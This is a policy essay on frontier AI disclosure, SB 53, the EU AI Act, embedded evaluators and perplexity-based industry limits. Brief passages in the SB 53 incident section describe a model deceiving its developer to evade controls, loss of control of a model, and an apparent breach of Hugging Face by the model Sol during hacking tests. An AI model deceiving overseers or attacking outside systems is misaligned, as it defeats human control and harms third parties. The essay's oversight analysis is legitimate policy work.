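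### What should stay secret

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a "transparency-security trade-off" in which openness lets people hold a company to account but can also help those who would exploit the information. OpenAI wrote four scenarios for novel biological threats and shared them with selected outside experts but not the public. It also withheld parts of its internal Safeguards Report that could help attackers.

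Developers can also reasonably withhold test questions, because later models may score well by remembering the answers if the questions end up in training data. Reed and colleagues think a developer can still publish one example, with dangerous details removed. A single example from Anthropic's 33 private questions on biological weapons would have shown whether they tested factual recall or planning.

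Commercial reasons for secrecy are weaker because the secrecy mainly benefits the company. A developer may fairly want to protect its software's design, but it can do that without hiding how often a model failed.

Most of what was missing from the Sol finding does not seem dangerous to publish. OpenAI should keep an unpatched browser flaw secret, but an attacker would gain very little from knowing the pre-set score, the decision rule, or that Sol had attacked 12 projects 50 times each. The most plausible objection is that attackers could use precise figures to work out how persistent they need to be, but OpenAI already publishes how often its monitors miss dangerous requests, which is more useful to an attacker.

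McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers share any details that really are hazardous with an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and print that body's statement in the card. Reed and colleagues counted a criterion as met if a developer did this. This arrangement is a good compromise as long as the independent body can publish criticism. The Future of Life Institute found that some developers pay the outside testers who evaluate them, and that companies disclose little about how free testers are to publish.

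*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) sets out how much a developer could share with testers. At the lowest level, the developer would describe its own test runs, including any conflicting results. At a higher level, it could hand over full transcripts, which would let testers find mistakes in its methods. To limit the danger, it could remove sensitive passages, give the riskiest reports only to testers with strong security, or require non-disclosure agreements. These agreements should cover the hazardous details but not the tester's conclusion, because otherwise they could keep a serious disagreement from the public.

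Developers now revise system cards after release. If they did not mark the changes, readers could not tell what a company knew when it launched the model. OpenAI's online card for GPT-5.6 has a change log and labels a passage on prompt injection as added on August 3. Readers can compare it with a fixed copy from July 9. The log is only a partial solution, because OpenAI also updates the comparison scores for older models from one card to the next, and warns that the updated scores may differ slightly from those it first published.

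For Sol, OpenAI could have combined these remedies with little extra effort. The UK AI Security Institute already had early access to the model and detailed information about its safeguards. OpenAI could also have shown the institute the VulnLMP records and asked it to state publicly how many targets and runs there were and whether the search was thorough enough to rule out Critical.

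## What law and outside auditors add

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. Since January 1, 2026, the state has been able to sue those that don't. Before then, a developer that ignored its own framework risked little more than criticism. Developers still choose their own thresholds and decide what to do when tests leave a model's status unclear. *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a summary by the law firm Goodwin, calls SB 1047, an earlier bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, a stricter version of the same law.

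### What SB 53 requires

The Act covers models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train, and it puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It addresses catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or destroying more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident. The table follows the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law.

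| Provision | What a large developer must do | What it can still choose |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | Write, publish and comply with a framework on ten topics, including thresholds and internal use | Where the thresholds lie and what they trigger |
| Changes | Review the framework yearly; publish material changes, with a justification, within 30 days | Whether to make it stricter or looser |
| New models | Publish summaries of the risk assessments, their results and the part outside evaluators played, no later than deployment | Which tests to run |
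| Internal use | Send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its risk assessments every three months | Another reasonable schedule |
| Statements | Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework | How much to say beyond the required summaries |

The requirement in the first row makes a voluntary policy partly binding. Once a company has published a threshold and a response to it, the state can sue if the company ignores them. But the company can rewrite the policy, and it has up to 30 days to publish the change. Anthropic narrowed its security standard eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, which would have been legal under SB 53 as long as Anthropic published a justification.

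The definition of catastrophic risk may also limit what the state can enforce. A cyberattack counts only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". Much of OpenAI's High level in cybersecurity concerns people who use a model to help them attack. A company that broke a promise about such misuse could argue that the Act doesn't cover the promise, and the state could answer that the duty to comply covers the whole framework.

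The reporting duty makes it illegal for a large developer to publish a system card late, but it doesn't ensure that the card is good. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 included no criterion for ruling out the Critical level, and the Act doesn't require one. Giving a few customers early access counts as deployment unless the access is mainly for developing or evaluating the model.

The summaries of internal risks partly cover models that never get a system card. These summaries go to a state office in confidence and are exempt from California's public records law. A developer could also train a model, put it to work and lose control of it between two quarterly summaries.

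Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. Apart from actual catastrophes, only two kinds of event count. In the first, stolen weights or loss of control of a model injures or kills someone. In the second, a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The July breach of Hugging Face injured nobody, so it could only count as the second kind, and OpenAI could argue that a hacking test is designed to elicit such behaviour. The reporting duty may therefore not have covered one of the most serious incidents on record.

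### Who can enforce it

Only California's Attorney General can sue for the Act's penalties, which run up to $1 million per violation depending on severity. A $1 million penalty is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company the Act classes as large. A company would probably worry more about the lawsuit itself, because the state could demand its internal records. A watchdog such as the Midas Project can complain about a release but can't bring a case.

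The Act also protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. They can report to the Attorney General if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the Act or poses a specific and substantial danger to the public. If the company retaliates, they can sue. Once they show that their disclosure contributed to the retaliation, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway. This may be the most useful part of the law for doubtful designations, because these employees see results that never reach a system card.

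### A developer that guesses wrong

The invented trial in the first section found an inconclusive uplift of 2.5 against a threshold of 3. The developer might decide that its model is below the threshold, say so in the system card, and release the model with ordinary protections. A year later, a much larger trial could find an uplift of 3.4.

Whether the developer broke its framework depends almost entirely on what the framework required in cases of doubt. Under a rule like Anthropic's in 2025, the developer had to act as though the model had passed the threshold, so it broke the rule on the day of release and would have done so even if the later trial had found an uplift of 2. Under a framework like OpenAI's, which calls for a holistic judgement, the developer probably complied if the right people reviewed the evidence, even though they reached the wrong answer.

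The statement in the system card was false. The Act excuses a false statement if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances. By the calculation in the first section, there was a 27% chance that the true uplift was above 3, so a flat claim that the model was below the threshold is hard to call reasonable. The developer would have been safe if it had written that its best estimate was 2.5 and that it could not exclude 3. After the second trial, it could no longer repeat the old claim, although the Act does not clearly require it to correct the old card.

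The good-faith exception covers statements only. A developer that broke its own framework can't escape a penalty by showing that it meant well.

So the developer with the strict rule is liable and the one with the vague rule probably isn't, although both released the same model on the same evidence. Any company's lawyers would notice this difference, and it gives companies a reason to keep their frameworks vague. Anthropic dropped its precautionary rule less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, but it gave other reasons, and there is no evidence that the law influenced the decision.

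Injured people could still sue for negligence, because SB 53 leaves other legal remedies in place. A court would ask whether a careful developer would have added the safeguards. American courts sometimes decide this by weighing the burden of a precaution against the probability and size of the harm, much like the comparison of missed dangers with false alarms in the first section.

### The European safety margin

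The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks. A company can show that it complies by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which dates from July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must still meet the Act's duties another way.

Under the Code's safety chapter, a signatory divides each main risk into tiers based largely on what a model can do. It then decides whether the risk is acceptable, allowing a safety margin for the limits of its tests and safeguards. It must send the EU's AI Office a report that describes the model and explains the signatory's reasoning, normally by the time the model goes on the market.

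In the invented case, a developer using a 20% margin would have treated any result above 2.4 as over the threshold, so 2.5 would have triggered the safeguards. With a 10% margin, the cutoff would have been 2.7 and the model would have passed. The Code does not fix the size of the margin, but the developer has to justify its choice to officials who can question it. SB 53 has no comparable step.

The European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's duties on these developers since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so, and order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

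These powers let the Commission judge whether a company's safeguards are good enough and whether it kept its commitments. But the burden of proof shifts to the Commission when it wants to order new safeguards against a systemic risk. Its own evaluation must first have raised a serious and substantiated concern, which is hard to establish when the tests are inconclusive.

### OpenAI's legal framework and its voluntary one

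Since May 2026, OpenAI has had a *Frontier Governance Framework* alongside its Preparedness Framework. The newer document serves as OpenAI's framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of the framework the company maintains under the EU Code. The Preparedness Framework also covers practices that "go beyond current legal requirements".

The legal document has three tiers for cyber and weapons risks, and the upper two match High and Critical almost word for word. But the law changed some of the content. Severe harm now starts at around 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, far below the Preparedness Framework's threshold. Manipulation, one of the risks in the EU Code, is back in scope after OpenAI dropped persuasion from the older framework in 2025, but OpenAI has not yet set tiers for it.

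OpenAI gives precautionary designations as an example of a safety margin, writing that "out of an abundance of caution" it has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule out that they were. This describes past practice and does not commit OpenAI to repeating it. A developer in the invented case could have published the same sentence and still declined to designate its model.

The legal framework omits two of the most contested duties in the Preparedness Framework. It does not require OpenAI to halt development at the top tier, or to have misalignment safeguards before large-scale internal use of a model at the second cyber tier. It allows OpenAI to deploy a model at any tier if the company judges the remaining risk acceptable. OpenAI's statement that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk was therefore enough to meet the legal framework's test for release, regardless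 of what the Preparedness Framework's duty to halt required.

This could put the duty to halt beyond the reach of SB 53. The Attorney General might reply that the Act defines a framework by its contents, and that OpenAI says the two documents together describe its practices. False claims about following the Preparedness Framework would also still be risky for OpenAI, because they would be statements about how it manages catastrophic risk. But a company that wants to promise more than the law requires now has an obvious way to prevent courts from enforcing the extra promises.

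The legal document improves on the voluntary one in places. OpenAI has to record why it considers a model's risk acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would undermine that conclusion, which its system cards have tended to leave out. It must also decide every six months whether to update the report on its most capable models. Two companies in the group are responsible for compliance, OpenAI OpCo in California and OpenAI Ireland in the EU. Consulting outside experts is still optional, since OpenAI says only that it "may" do so.

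### Other states and the White House Accord

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It resembles SB 53 but gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and allows larger fines for repeat violations. Illinois will require outside audits from 2028.

California's AB 1405, in its 2025 form, would require people who audit AI systems to enrol with the state and follow independence rules. The state's SB 813, as first introduced, would let approved private bodies certify developers and give certified companies a defence against some lawsuits. That would encourage companies to submit to outside checks, but if a certifier accepted a threshold that was too lax, the victims would bear the losses. By contrast, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes that companies remain liable for the harm they cause even when they have met every safety rule, according to InfoCom's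 *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but nobody can enforce the agreement in court. Amodei welcomed it but warned that a single company breaking its voluntary commitments could endanger the public. California could still penalise a large developer for falsely claiming to have put the promised controls in place.

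### What auditors can see

In September, two weeks before the Accord, Amodei (2026) had made a similar promise in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, committing Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators. These are outsiders from organisations such as METR who have continuing access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would host them too. The evaluators are supposed to check whether a company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of its models and training methods. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reported that they had started work at Anthropic by the end of November.

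Anthropic already publishes hundreds of pages about its models, but *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) highlights Amodei's concession that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Embedded evaluators can see more than a company chooses to publish. *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* (NDTV Profit) reports that they would have access to offices, systems and internal risk assessments, and could publish their findings with limited restrictions for confidentiality and security.

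With that access, evaluators could have answered several questions that outsiders could not. In May 2025, an evaluator at Anthropic could have found out when the company concluded that it could not rule out CBRN-3, and therefore whether the older security standard applied to Opus 4. At OpenAI in August 2026, an evaluator could have checked whether a Critical standard existed before the large training run restarted. Both questions could have been answered by looking at dates and documents, without any new tests.

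Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks, but bank supervisors have more power because they work for a public authority that can order the bank to act. An embedded evaluator is there at the company's invitation and can only report what it finds. If the company ends the arrangement, the public may learn that something went wrong without finding out what it was.

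### Who pays them and what they judge

In October, Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had shown to members of Congress. Under the draft, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report an imminent risk within 72 hours of finishing their assessment, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Developers could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results.

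That condition stops a developer from tying payment to a result, but a developer that picks its own evaluator can still hire a more lenient one the next year. It would be safer for a public body to assign the evaluators and pay them from a fee shared by all large developers. Amodei's November proposals go partway towards this, since government agencies or licensed third parties would carry out the required tests.

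An auditor also needs a standard to audit against, and under most frameworks an auditor can only check whether the company complied. An auditor could confirm that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed a model and that the tests ran as OpenAI described, but could not fault the company for accepting too much risk, because the framework sets no limit on it. Embedded evaluators could likewise find that a company broke its promises and publicly criticise a weak threshold, but a weak threshold is not a violation under a voluntary scheme.

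To judge whether a threshold is adequate, an auditor needs a standard from outside the company and someone with the power to enforce it. Anthropic's draft bill would give the government the power to block a model, but only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026).

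A precautionary designation covers cases where nobody can prove that a model is dangerous. OpenAI had no such proof about ChatGPT agent, so under Anthropic's leaked draft bill the government could hardly have stopped the agent's release, even without safeguards. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic said it would revise the bill after safety advocates complained that it would make a dangerous model harder to stop.

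Amodei's November essay puts more of the burden on developers, who would have to assess risks before training a powerful model as well as before releasing it. The law could block training or use if a model's abilities passed set limits without matching progress on safety. He also proposed a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model could help build its successor. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait voluntarily, less than a quarter of the shortest wait he wants the law to require. The difference gives a fair idea of how far a company will go when its rivals don't have to do the same.

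### A threshold for every developer

OpenAI has proposed thresholds that all developers would share. Its earlier *AI progress and recommendations* called for frontier labs to agree on common safety principles, but in November 2026 the company suggested a way to measure when a limit applies. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argued for comparing models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. A lower perplexity means better prediction, and a model that always gave the correct piece a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2.

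Pachocki wanted developers to commit to not crossing common limits, "based on perplexity and other measurements", until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. He suggested that one such milestone might be a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors. On November 30, OpenAI adopted the idea in a post titled *People must remain in control of the future*, where it said that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards.

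A shared limit would remove one of the weakest excuses for skipping a precaution, which is that a rival already sells a similar model without safeguards. Perplexity also has practical advantages over the tests behind most designations, because a developer can measure it during training, before the model is finished, and neither the model's refusals nor the choice of tools affects it.

But perplexity could miss a lot as a sign of danger. It measures only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Zvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score about the same in OpenAI's own figures, although they are almost three years apart. Most of the progress between them came from later training and from models that reason before they answer. OpenAI made its first precautionary designation in biology during that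 period, yet perplexity, if it had been the only basis for a limit, would have shown almost no change.

The scores are also hard to compare between companies, because models split text into pieces differently and companies test them on different data. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief made this objection, and that researchers at Google DeepMind added that a low score does not prove a model is accurate. An agreed test set would solve part of the problem, but someone independent would have to keep it secret, since a model trained on the texts would predict them too well.

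OpenAI proposes to use perplexity alongside other evaluations, which would make the limit more reliable but bring back the doubts perplexity was supposed to avoid. Its post includes no figure for the first threshold. Pachocki's essay did not specify what the milestone would be, how to measure it or who would verify it, according to a Reuters report cited by International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). OpenAI also expects that interpreting the standards will take "some degree of judgment". Unless an outside body makes that judgement, each company will again decide for itself whether its safeguards are sufficient.

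Companies that agree with each other to hold back a product may also violate competition law. Amodei thinks governments might have to grant limited exemptions for cooperation on safety.

### Objections to stricter rules

President Trump argues that strict rules could slow American progress and let China catch up. This is a serious objection to a waiting period or a limit on training. Amodei accepts part of it, since he wants tighter export controls so that American companies can be careful without falling behind. The objection is much weaker against an audit. Letting an evaluator read the test records takes a developer little time, and so does writing down a decision rule before a test begins.

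OpenAI has been wary of giving officials control over releases. In September it called for international standards on testing, human oversight and incident reports, but said these would not automatically create licensing, mandatory reviews before release or approval requirements, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI*. Even without such requirements, common definitions would let outsiders compare companies' results, though they would not settle who decides when the results are unclear.

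Some critics suspect that large developers want rules that smaller rivals can't afford, a charge Amodei acknowledges. SB 53 mostly avoids this problem by placing its main duties on companies with high revenues. A requirement to host a team of evaluators would be more expensive, so it would need a similar revenue cutoff.

*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's November proposals met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Some critics wanted him to go further. *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (Common Dreams, 2026) quotes Representative Greg Casar, who has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI that is "too powerful for humans to control". Such a ban would need a test for when a model is too powerful, and developers would argue over borderline results as they do now.

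The best objection to writing a test score into law is that models outgrow tests within months, so the score would soon be too easy or irrelevant. Laws adapt slowly. Under SB 53, for example, a state department must recommend each year whether to update even the definition of a frontier model, and the legislature must then act for any change to take effect.

That is a good reason not to put test scores into law, but lawmakers could put the burden of proof on developers instead. A developer that couldn't show its model was below a threshold would have to apply the safeguards for that threshold, whatever tests were current. Anthropic worked under a rule like this in 2025 and still released its models. A legal requirement would give companies a reason to set their thresholds higher, so it would only work if someone outside the company could reject a threshold that was too lenient.
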